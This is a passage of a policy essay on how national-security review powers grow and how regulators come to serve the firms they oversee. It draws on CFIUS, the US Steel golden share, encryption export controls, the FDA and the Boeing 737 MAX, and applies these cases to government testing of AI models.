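These features did make the conditions much easier to detect. The orders record which requests the FCC refused and why, and Gomez's dissent set out the case against the majority. In the Paramount proceeding, companies could lobby the FCC privately but had to disclose their contacts, so anyone can compare Skydance's objection in January with its offer in July. There is no comparable public record of Anthropic's talks with the government in June 2026.

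## What do export licences and foreign-investment review show about growing scope?

Officials who control exports and foreign investment apply a national security standard that is about as vague as the FCC's. Unlike the FCC, which publishes its orders, they do much of their work in secret, so their record is a closer guide to AI review. Officials also used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

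### From watching foreign investment to blocking it

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were buying American assets. Its purpose, according to a Treasury memorandum cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The Joint Economic Committee's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2006) notes that Ford gave CFIUS few responsibilities. CFIUS met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

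The government obtained concessions from foreign buyers even when CFIUS had no power to block their deals, because its members had other powers that mattered to the buyers. In 1983 a Japanese company dropped its bid for a specialty steel producer when the Defense Department classified the metals the producer made. In 1985 another Japanese company bought an American maker of specialised ball bearings for the military after agreeing to keep production in the United States.

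In 1988, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the president block a foreign takeover if he had credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security and concluded that other laws were inadequate. The original draft also covered threats to "essential commerce". The Reagan administration objected that this would turn a defence power into an economic one, and Congress removed the phrase. Congress also removed joint ventures and licensing agreements from the draft's scope.

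| Year | Legal step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Executive order | Monitoring of foreign investment, with no power to block |
| 1988 | Exon-Florio amendment | Presidential power to block mergers, acquisitions and takeovers |
| 1992 | Byrd amendment | Investigation of buyers controlled by foreign governments, if the deal could affect security |
| 2007 | Foreign Investment and National Security Act | Critical infrastructure, energy assets and critical technologies as factors; a statutory basis for the committee; more reporting to Congress |
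| 2018 | Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act | Some non-controlling investments; sensitive personal data; real estate near military sites and ports; some compulsory filings |

The 2007 act followed a public outcry over a Dubai company's plan to run terminals at six American ports. The Congressional Research Service finds that the act's new factors brought economic considerations into the review in a way that Congress had specifically rejected in 1988. The 2018 act responded mainly to Chinese investment in technology. Under its rules, CFIUS can review even a minority stake in a business that holds sensitive data on more than a million people, if the investor would gain a board seat or certain other rights. President Biden used the real estate power in 2024 to order a forced sale, which Mondaq records as the first presidential action on such a deal.

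CFIUS now reviews far more than it did in 1988, but this growth was mostly adaptation rather than mission creep. Congress approved most of the new categories in open votes, and those categories had some connection to security. For example, a foreign intelligence service could use personal data to blackmail officials or put surveillance equipment in a building beside a military base.

### Growth that Congress did not vote for

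CFIUS also extended its reach through its own practice. Its members negotiated conditions with buyers, and the Congressional Research Service describes the early agreements as having "an uncertain basis in statute". Companies began discussing deals with officials before filing, which gave both sides time to negotiate before the legal deadlines started to run. In 2006, when the French company Alcatel bought Lucent, the government reserved the right to reopen its approval if the companies materially broke their security agreement. Until then, companies had treated approval as final, and business groups objected to the change.

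In 2007 Congress gave a firm legal basis to conditions, a practice that officials had invented. The act also let the president and the committee consider "such other factors" as they thought appropriate, even in a single case. That clause makes the two kinds of growth harder to separate, because Congress voted to let officials widen their own criteria.

The figures below give some idea of the scale. Those for 2009 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the rest from CFIUS's annual reports. A notice is a full filing, while a declaration is a short one that has been available since 2018.

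| Year | Notices | Investigations | Declarations | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 65 | 25 | None | 0 |
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | None | 1 |
| 2017 | 237 | 172 | None | 1 |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 20 | 1 |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 154 | 0 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 140 | 2 |

Investigations more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, before Congress passed the 2018 act. Officials may have become stricter under the old law, or buyers may have proposed riskier deals. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and they include some deals more than once because companies often withdraw a notice and refile it. Total filings peaked at 440 in 2022 and fell to 347 by 2025, so a wider legal remit did not produce steadily more cases.

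Presidents rarely block a deal, but the possibility gives the committee a strong position in negotiations. In 2025 it adopted conditions or other protective measures for 25 notices, about 12% of the total. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. In most of the withdrawals, officials had told the companies of a security risk and the companies wanted more time to consider terms. At the end of the year the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions.

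Most of the conditions that CFIUS lists clearly relate to security, such as separating computer networks or restricting who can see sensitive technology. The committee's use of conditions can also decline. It ended 23 agreements and conditions in 2025, and the law firm Pillsbury found that several measures of their use had fallen, partly because government funding lapsed. Pillsbury also noted that having fewer agreements fit the administration's policy of speeding up investment.

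### The golden share in US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, summarise his grounds as a possible threat to national security, infrastructure and supply chain resilience. Electoral politics also played a part. Trump and his Democratic rivals had all campaigned against the deal in 2024, according to *Trump officials blocked US Steel from stopping work at plant*, and Fortune (2025) calls US Steel's home state a premier battleground.

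Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. They promised about $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and gave the government a golden share, with a veto over certain company decisions. Golden shares are more common in Europe, where governments have kept them in some defence companies. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews".

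If the risk is that a foreign owner might leave the United States short of steel, some of the terms address it much better than others.

| Term | Bearing on the stated risk |
|---|---|
| Keep enough capacity in the United States to meet demand | Direct |
| Veto on moving production abroad | Direct |
| No interference when US Steel seeks trade protection | Indirect; may help domestic production survive |
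| $11 billion of investment | Plausible if it adds or preserves capacity; the public terms do not explain the amount |
| Veto on closing or idling certain American plants | Depends on whether national capacity would fall |
| Veto on changing the company's name or moving its headquarters | Little or none |

Friedman and colleagues say it is unclear whether Nippon Steel offered the investment or officials asked for it. The officials' role in setting the length of the arrangement is clearer. The Daily Upside reports that Nippon Steel wanted the share's powers to end after three or four years and that the administration refused. Holland and Alper of Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the share "perpetual". A veto with no end date may be needed if the risk is lasting, but it can also remain in force after the reason for it is gone.

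The rule for who controls the share is harder to justify on security grounds. According to securities filings described by PublicSource, Trump or someone he chooses controls it while he is president, but under any other president control passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. This difference doesn't reduce the stated risk, because the supply of steel doesn't depend on who is president. In a letter that November, Trump (2025) named a Commerce official to use the share's powers and appointed another to the company's board.

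By then the administration had already threatened to use its golden share. In September 2025 US Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, although it planned to keep paying them. Lutnick called the chief executive to say he would not allow the shutdown, according to Fortune (2025), and the company reversed its decision within days. The White House confirmed in a statement that it had intervened with "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as quoted in WTTW News' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

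This use fits the security risk poorly. US Steel planned to concentrate the work at plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana, not abroad, and had shut down Granite City's last working blast furnace in 2023, long before Nippon Steel took over. An American-owned steelmaker could have made the same decision without government approval, which suggests that the government was using a review of foreign ownership to protect local jobs, although an official could argue that a spare site makes supply more resilient.

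The golden share therefore combines relevant conditions with unrelated ones. The president had legal authority to demand a security agreement and did so openly. The scope grew afterwards, when officials applied a term written for national supply to a single plant.

### The encryption bargain

In the 1990s the American government used export law to influence how companies designed software. It classified strong cryptography as a munition. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

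Intelligence agencies and the police feared losing the ability to read messages they intercepted. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would hold, but few customers wanted it. In late 1996 the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years from January 1997 if they committed to building key recovery, a means for the government to obtain keys, into future products. Permission lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on their progress. The government also moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls and gave the Justice Department a say in licensing.

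Key recovery was related to the stated risk, because it would have helped agencies read the messages of foreign criminals and spies. But it could also have extended the effects of export control to domestic users. Americans could legally use any encryption at home, though a company that wanted to sell one product worldwide would have had to build key recovery into the domestic version too. The FBI's director went further and called for access to domestic encryption. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill that would have required such access, but it never became law.

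The administration instead dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in September 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a one-time technical review. Some licensing and reporting duties remained, but the government no longer offered export permission in return for changes to product design.

Foreign competition was probably the main reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. The mathematics was public, so a ban on American exports could not keep strong encryption from foreign buyers. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies could therefore show that they were losing sales while the targets of surveillance bought encryption elsewhere. The companies lobbied together, and more than half of the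 House sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

The 56-bit concession also lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. Customers had little reason to accept government access to their keys in exchange for encryption that a modest company could break. Cryptographers had also warned that stores of recoverable keys would attract thieves. Lawsuits added pressure, especially *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a mathematician challenged the controls as a restriction on speech.

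### A share of chip sales

Officials asked Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, for money. In April 2025, the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China because of the risk that it would support Chinese military computing. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China under licence.

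The American government's 15% share of the price of chips sold to China is a clear example of an unrelated concession. A chip can do the same work for a Chinese military laboratory whether or not the government receives that share. Officials argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that argument supports granting the licence rather than charging for it. The payment also gave the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

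The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Officials then arranged to collect the money through an import tariff rather than an export licence fee. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 required independent testing in the United States before the chips went to China. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, so they must pass through American customs to be tested, and a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on them at entry. The tariff has a firmer legal basis than a licence fee, though a court might ask whether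 sending the chips through the United States turns a forbidden export tax into a lawful import duty.

The practical result was small at first. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

### What widened these powers, and what narrowed them

| Power | What widened it | What limited it | What outsiders could check |
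|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-investment review | Alarming deals, new laws, negotiated conditions | Deadlines, Congress, policy favouring investment | Annual counts and presidential orders; very little about single cases |
| Golden share | Presidential approval of one politically prominent deal | Nothing comparable so far | Securities filings and company summaries |
| Encryption controls | Fear of losing access to messages | Foreign products, united industry, lawsuits | Published rules and the encryption itself |
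| Chip payments | A president seeking revenue from licences | Legal doubts and China's reluctance to buy | Public announcements; no published rule for the 15% |

Secrecy hindered outside checks most in foreign-investment review. The law usually bars CFIUS from disclosing even that a company has filed. Companies have good reasons to want this, but it prevents anyone outside government from comparing the conditions CFIUS imposes on similar buyers. Congress can request confidential briefings. Courts are less able to help because they can review whether the process was fair, but not the president's decision that a deal threatens security.

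The encryption controls also rested partly on classified intelligence. But in 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received secret briefings, concluded that the public could reasonably debate the policy without the classified material. Critics could show that 56-bit keys were weak, or that foreigners sold stronger products, without knowing which messages the government was reading.

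Officials announced both the chip payments and the Granite City intervention with some pride, so publicity did not deter them. It restrains officials only when they expect the public to disapprove, and many voters like to see a government earn money or save a steel plant.

### What carries over to AI models

The history of CFIUS suggests that the scope of AI review will grow in jumps. Congress usually changed the committee's powers after a particular deal caused alarm, and a serious cyberattack by an AI model could lead it to expand AI review in the same way. The expansion might be justified, but legislators acting after a scare may also add open-ended clauses like the one in the 2007 act.

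Deadlines may restrain AI reviewers less than they appear to. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model, but companies dealing with CFIUS learned to negotiate before the review period began and to refile when it expired. A developer might similarly show officials an unfinished model months ahead, or postpone its own launch to avoid a dispute, so the process could last longer than 30 days without officials formally exceeding the limit.

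The key recovery bargain is the closest precedent for trading permission to release a product for a change in its design. In an AI version, regulators might let a developer launch a model if the developer promised to build government monitoring into the next one. The monitoring might catch attackers, so the condition could pass a test of relevance. But developers usually serve one model to customers everywhere, so a feature that officials wanted for foreign users would probably reach Americans too.

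The forces that ended that bargain are weaker in frontier AI. A competent foreign programmer could write strong encryption from published papers, but building a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so foreign competition may soon undermine controls on an existing model, though it may do less to stop officials from controlling the next one. The encryption industry also had many companies and millions of customers who wanted the same thing. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and each has a reason to concede before a rival does.

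## Do agencies that approve products end up serving the firms they regulate?

In the encryption and chip cases, officials wanted something from companies. Approval rules can also benefit companies, by keeping rivals out or by letting through products that needed closer review. Economists have looked for these effects in data on whole countries and professions, and one study used a million decisions by individual examiners.

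### Opening a company in 85 countries

Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002), in *The Regulation of Entry*, counted the official steps an ordinary small company had to complete before opening in 1999. Canada required 2 and the Dominican Republic 21. The average was about ten steps, which took at least 47 business days even if no official caused a delay. In Georgia, an entrepreneur could spend 69 business days and $375 on the official route, or pay an advisory firm $610 and finish in three days.

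The study compared three explanations for such rules. If permits protect the public, countries that require more of them should have better products and less pollution. If established firms have captured the rules, those countries should have weaker competition and higher profits. If permits exist so that officials can collect payments for granting them, those countries should be more corrupt. This third explanation, the "tollbooth" view, draws on McChesney's work on rent extraction.

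The results fit the tollbooth view best. Countries that required more steps did not do better on product quality, water pollution or deaths from accidental poisoning. Among the 78 countries with corruption data, those that required more steps scored worse. With income held constant, requiring ten fewer steps was associated with a better corruption score, by about the gap between France and Italy. More democratic governments also required fewer steps, even at the same income. The evidence for capture by industry was weaker. Publicly traded firms were no more profitable where entry was harder, though Djankov and colleagues considered their profit figures very crude.

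These are correlations between countries, so they don't establish that permits cause corruption. A country with bad courts might rely on permits because it has no better way to police business, and it might be corrupt for the same reasons. Djankov and colleagues checked measures of press freedom and the courts and found much the same pattern, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out.

The study also has limited bearing on safety reviews. It assumed a company that was exempt from rules specific to its industry, and an average of only about half a step per country dealt with safety, health or the environment. The study is evidence against permits that examine very little, and an agency that tests a drug or an aircraft might do much better.

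### Licences to work

Occupational licences are supposed to test competence. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2009) estimated from a telephone survey of 2,513 Americans in the summer of 2008 that 29% of workers needed a government licence for their job. In the early 1950s, state licensing laws covered less than 5% of the workforce.

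That comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth because the older figure leaves out federal and local licences. State licences alone covered at least 20% by 2000. The survey's response rate was only 17.9%, and a larger Census survey cited in Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (2020) gives a lower figure, 22.3% in 2016. Even so, licensing has clearly become much more common.

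Kleiner and Krueger found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable workers without a licence. Government certification had a much smaller effect. A certificate shows that someone has passed a test, but it doesn't stop others from doing the work. The difference suggests that excluding competitors raises pay more than proving skill does. Their account of how licensing laws are won is close to Stigler's. Professional associations raise money from members, lobby the chairs of the relevant legislative committees and supply volunteers for campaigns, often with little opposition.

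But higher pay could also reflect better work. Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner also found wage gains, and left open whether they came from political influence or from reputations that customers value. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, partly addressed this question by comparing occupations that some states regulate more heavily than others. They estimated that licensing destroyed 12% of an occupation's surplus, meaning its total value to workers and consumers beyond what it costs them. Consumers were willing to pay more under licensing, which offset 80% of the rise in prices, so they apparently saw some benefit in the licences.

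The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* reports that licensing raised workers' average wages by 15%, but they still lost overall because a licence takes time and money to obtain. Workers bore 70% of the loss from licensing. If workers as a group lose, licensing looks less like a benefit that an occupation has won from the state. Those already working when the law passed might still gain, however, if the new requirements applied only to newcomers.

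### Patent examiners and their next employers

Unlike these studies, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, could observe officials deciding individual cases, because the US Patent and Trademark Office records which examiner handled each application. They linked just over a million applications, filed between 2001 and 2015, to lists of patent lawyers and agents to identify the examiners who later took up those professions.

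Patent examiners have good reason to think about their next job. After two years at the office, they earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Nearly all who leave for patent work join law firms, which file applications for inventors. The office's letters include the names of both the examiner and the firm, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors must review junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this check as mostly a rubber stamp.

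Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure, equivalent to 8.5 percentage points, comes from the most demanding comparison, which accounts for the possibility that some examiners are generous to everyone and some firms file better applications. The study also tested several other explanations one by one.

| Possible innocent explanation | Test | Result |
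|---|---|---|
| The examiner liked one particular firm | Look at other firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer | They received 5 percentage points more grants |
| The leniency had nothing to do with finding a job | Compare years of strong and weak hiring | The effect was strongest when firms were hiring |
| Good applications made the examiner want to join the firm | Look at firms near the examiner's old university, which the examiner had chosen before joining the office | They received more grants, but only from examiners who later left |
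| The patents were better | Count later citations by other patents | Patents granted to future employers had 21% to 27% fewer |

The office also assigns applications to examiners almost at random within each technical group, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Examiners' later jobs were not randomly assigned, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all these results.

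Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same findings as a corrupt bargain. They also decline to recommend a ban on such moves, since the prospect of a better job may attract talented examiners and make them work harder. The bias affects few decisions, because examiners who later became practitioners handled only 7% of the applications, and only some of those came from a future employer.

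Other agencies show different patterns. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite earlier studies that tended not to find capture among bank examiners. Another study found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hired the harsher prosecutors. The hope of a private job may make a lawyer tougher because winning hard cases advertises her skill, whereas a patent examiner who rejects a firm's applications probably impresses the firm less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that the effects of such moves differ between agencies.

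### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. By the early 1990s, companies and patients were complaining about long waits. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees that the agency used to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions.

The FDA's average review time for new drugs fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

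A company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency earns nothing extra from an approval. The industry's influence comes mainly from the renewal of the fees, which Congress must reauthorise every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. Fees now cover about two thirds of the cost of reviewing human drugs, and the FDA would lose much of its staff if these talks failed, so it has reason to take the industry's complaints seriously. But patients also gain when a good drug arrives sooner, so faster review alone is not evidence of capture.

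The deadlines may have led the FDA to approve more unsafe drugs. A 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Harvard Gazette (2008) reported that the drugs approved just before a deadline were also more likely to need changes to their manufacturing or labels.

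The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers and sent the journal a detailed letter. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton called the difference between the two sets of data "considerable". He also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group was small and perhaps unusual. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science*, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

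Even if drugs approved just before a deadline do cause more problems later, the deadline may not be the only reason. Reviewers can clear a simple drug early, but a drug with worrying data is likely to keep them busy until the last week, and it might cause more problems however long the review lasted. Haste would also not amount to capture unless companies had sought the deadlines to weaken scrutiny. They had another obvious motive, since every month of waiting cost them sales.

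A drug cannot go on sale just because the FDA misses a deadline, and if the agency is short of time, it can refuse approval or ask for more data. Under the House's American AI Security Act, however, a developer could deploy its model if the government ran out of time. This rule protects the developer from delay, but it also gives the developer a reason to answer the examiners' questions slowly or confusingly.

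### Why the FDA sometimes resists industry

Carpenter, whose test for capture (with Moss) requires evidence of intent, does not think the FDA serves the drug industry. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency, he argued that its power depends on its reputation among doctors, scientists, patients and politicians, and that its officials protect that reputation. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better data on the sedative thalidomide while its American distributor pressed for approval. The drug was then found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey became a national hero, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1962.

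Approving a drug as harmful as thalidomide would damage the FDA's reputation for years, which gives the agency a reason to resist companies. Concern for its reputation can also push the agency to act faster. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists made delay look as shameful as a bad approval, and the agency loosened some of its rules. The change helped drug companies, although the pressure came from patients.

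Carpenter argued in 2004 that established firms can gain from an approval system without capturing it. A regulator that has reviewed many applications from one company knows how far to trust that company's data and may review the next application faster. Patients also press hardest for the first drug that treats a disease, so companies that enter the market later may wait longer for approval.

It is risky to infer capture from approval times. If AI examiners cleared a large developer's fifth model faster than a newcomer's first, they might be favouring the large developer or might just know its systems better. Comparing models with similar test results would help, but the newcomer would face the same delay in either case.

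Some FDA reviewers also go on to work for the industry they regulated. In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (who later became a senior FDA official) traced 55 medical reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. Unlike the patent study, this one did not compare how reviewers treated their future employers with how they treated other firms, so it does not show whether they favored those employers. Many reviewers would move to the industry even if all of them had been impartial, because an expert in cancer drugs has few other places to use her knowledge.

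### Faster review alongside cheaper drugs

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new kind of priority voucher. A company that received one could expect a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The agency said it would choose drugs that served national priorities, such as meeting a large unmet medical need or moving production to the United States. It later added affordability to those priorities.

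On 16 October 2025, President Trump announced an agreement with EMD Serono to cut the prices of its fertility drugs, and the FDA awarded a voucher to one of them, Pergoveris, the same day. Three weeks later, Trump announced price agreements with Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk. That day the FDA also released its next list of vouchers, which included Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron and Novo Nordisk's Wegovy.

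A lower price does not make a drug safer or more effective, so the price cuts were unrelated to the risks that the FDA reviews. Unlike most unrelated concessions, they stood to benefit patients, and officials announced them proudly. The FDA can also fairly consider price when it decides which applications to read first, because a drug that nobody can afford does little for public health. The matching dates do not establish what each side offered the other, but the government at least presented faster review and lower prices together.

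The FDA's reason for rewarding cooperation on prices with faster review is stronger than its legal authority to do so. Congress created the agency's older priority vouchers, which cover tropical diseases, rare childhood diseases and medical countermeasures, but the FDA set up the 2025 programme itself. It said that its scientific standards would stay the same and that it could take longer over a difficult application. Still, another administration could use faster review to reward something other than cooperation on prices, and companies that made no agreement must wait behind those that did.

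Reviewers may feel the pressure as well. A reviewer who finds a problem in week five of a two-month review knows that the president has already praised the deal. If the agency publishes its reviews of these drugs as fully as it usually does, researchers will be able to compare the drugs' safety records with those of similar drugs that had no voucher, but enough cases will take years to accumulate.

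### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly passengers in it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it delegate. Under the system in use for the 737 MAX, Boeing employees examined much of the company's own work and approved it on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing still paid them and decided on their promotions. About 1,500 Boeing employees had roles in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

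Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had played down MCAS to the FAA, partly to avoid a requirement for expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed such training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about this, but the committee found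 no evidence that they told the agency.

The report also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure. In other cases, FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical specialists.

A company that hides a test result deceives its regulator, which may still be loyal to the public. The overruled specialists are stronger evidence of capture, because the FAA knew about the danger they described and accepted the company's position anyway. There is also evidence of industry influence over Congress. Aerospace companies had lobbied for more delegation, and a law that Trump signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash, pushed the FAA further in that direction.

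Congress partly reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems and may not interfere with these employees' work. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a critical design feature, including how fast pilots will react, before delegating that feature's certification.

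Congress kept delegation itself, probably because the FAA could not have replaced so many specialists. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the system had given managers fewer chances to interfere, but that retaliation was still possible. Reorganisation probably cannot remove this risk entirely while the employees work for Boeing.

### How common is capture?

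The Boeing 737 MAX is famous because it crashed, and estimating the rate of capture from cases like this gives too high a figure. Suppose that 10 out of 100 agencies are captured, and that in a given decade each captured agency has a 50% chance of a public disaster and each sound one has a 5% chance. On average, there will be 5 disasters at captured agencies and 4.5 at sound ones. Someone who studied only the disasters would conclude that more than half of all agencies were captured, when the true share was a tenth.

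Aviation illustrates the same problem. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no scheduled American airline had a crash that killed more than one person. That record does not excuse the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, but an account of delegation has to include both.

Observers who rely on disasters to identify capture can also miss cases. A captured agency may block competitors with cheaper products without ever causing a visible accident. The licensing studies matter because they test for losses from blocked competition, which would not prompt an investigation.

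A sounder estimate would start with a list of decisions that nobody had chosen for their outcomes. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* comes a little closer to this. The pathway lets the FDA approve a drug on early signs of benefit, and the inspectors had concerns about 3 of the 24 drugs they reviewed. That share is worrying, but a concern about how the agency handled an approval falls well short of proving that a company influenced it. The figure also doesn't represent all drugs, since most go through the traditional approval process.

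No study gives a general rate of capture, and the best causal evidence addresses a narrow question. The patent study is strong evidence that the prospect of a job changes some officials' decisions, but it covers only one office, where junior staff had wide discretion and weak supervision. Kleiner and Soltas have fairly good evidence on what licensing costs, though their welfare figure depends on an economic model, and the cost does not show who wrote the rules or why. The FDA deadline studies and the comparison of 85 countries are suggestive at most.

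Among the working conditions that may encourage capture, reliance on industry staff has the clearest evidence behind it. In the MAX case, the government relied on people whose careers the company controlled, and evidence from the patent office shows that even a future employer can influence officials' decisions. The danger is greatest where nobody senior checks the work.

Dependence on company data is harder to judge because nearly every product regulator has it. The FDA relies on trials that drug companies run, but it can demand the underlying patient records, repeat the analysis and inspect the sites. The FAA was much less likely to catch a simulator result that Boeing had withheld. The most important factors are probably whether officials can check the data they receive and whether a company expects consequences if it leaves something out.

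Deadlines may lower the quality of a review even if the agency has not been captured. Fees could plausibly give drug companies influence through the negotiations held every five years, but there is little direct evidence that fees have changed decisions on particular drugs. Without the fees, the FDA would have fewer reviewers unless Congress paid for them, and a regulator with too few experts has to borrow them from industry, as the FAA did.

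## Who could capture the body that tests AI models?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, depends on developers for the models it tests and for many of the people who know how to test them. It depends on the administration for its director and for permission to publish. Developers or politicians could use that dependence to steer the centre.

### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. Each saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy. The table gives the six they chose most often. Its last column, which is not from the study, applies each channel to a testing centre.

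| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it could work in a testing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A developer publishes its own danger thresholds, and the centre adopts them because it has no time to write better ones |
| Advocacy | 13 | Developers meet examiners often, while the hospitals and banks that an attack would hit rarely do |
| Academic capture | 10 | The centre designs tests with university researchers who need developers' money or computing power |
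| Information management | 9 | A developer withholds details of a model's training, or answers questions slowly until the review period ends |
| Status | 7 | Examiners defer to the engineers who built the model and treat outside critics as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Friendly coverage makes it harder for officials to act on a worrying result |

Agenda-setting matters especially in testing because small technical choices can decide the result. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts. If examiners give it one attempt, it will probably fail and look harmless, but with ten independent attempts it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can usually try again, so allowing ten attempts is often more realistic, but a developer could find respectable technical reasons for allowing only one. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that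 companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

The counts show which channels the experts noticed, but a channel they mentioned often may have changed little. Wei and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random, and they contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the government had agreements to test models, so the interviewees could not describe how developers behaved towards examiners. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had.

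Some researchers have since become more alarmed. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies' control over regulation and public debate threatens the rule of law. But a company can greatly influence AI policy in general without changing the result of any test.

### What the centre needs from developers

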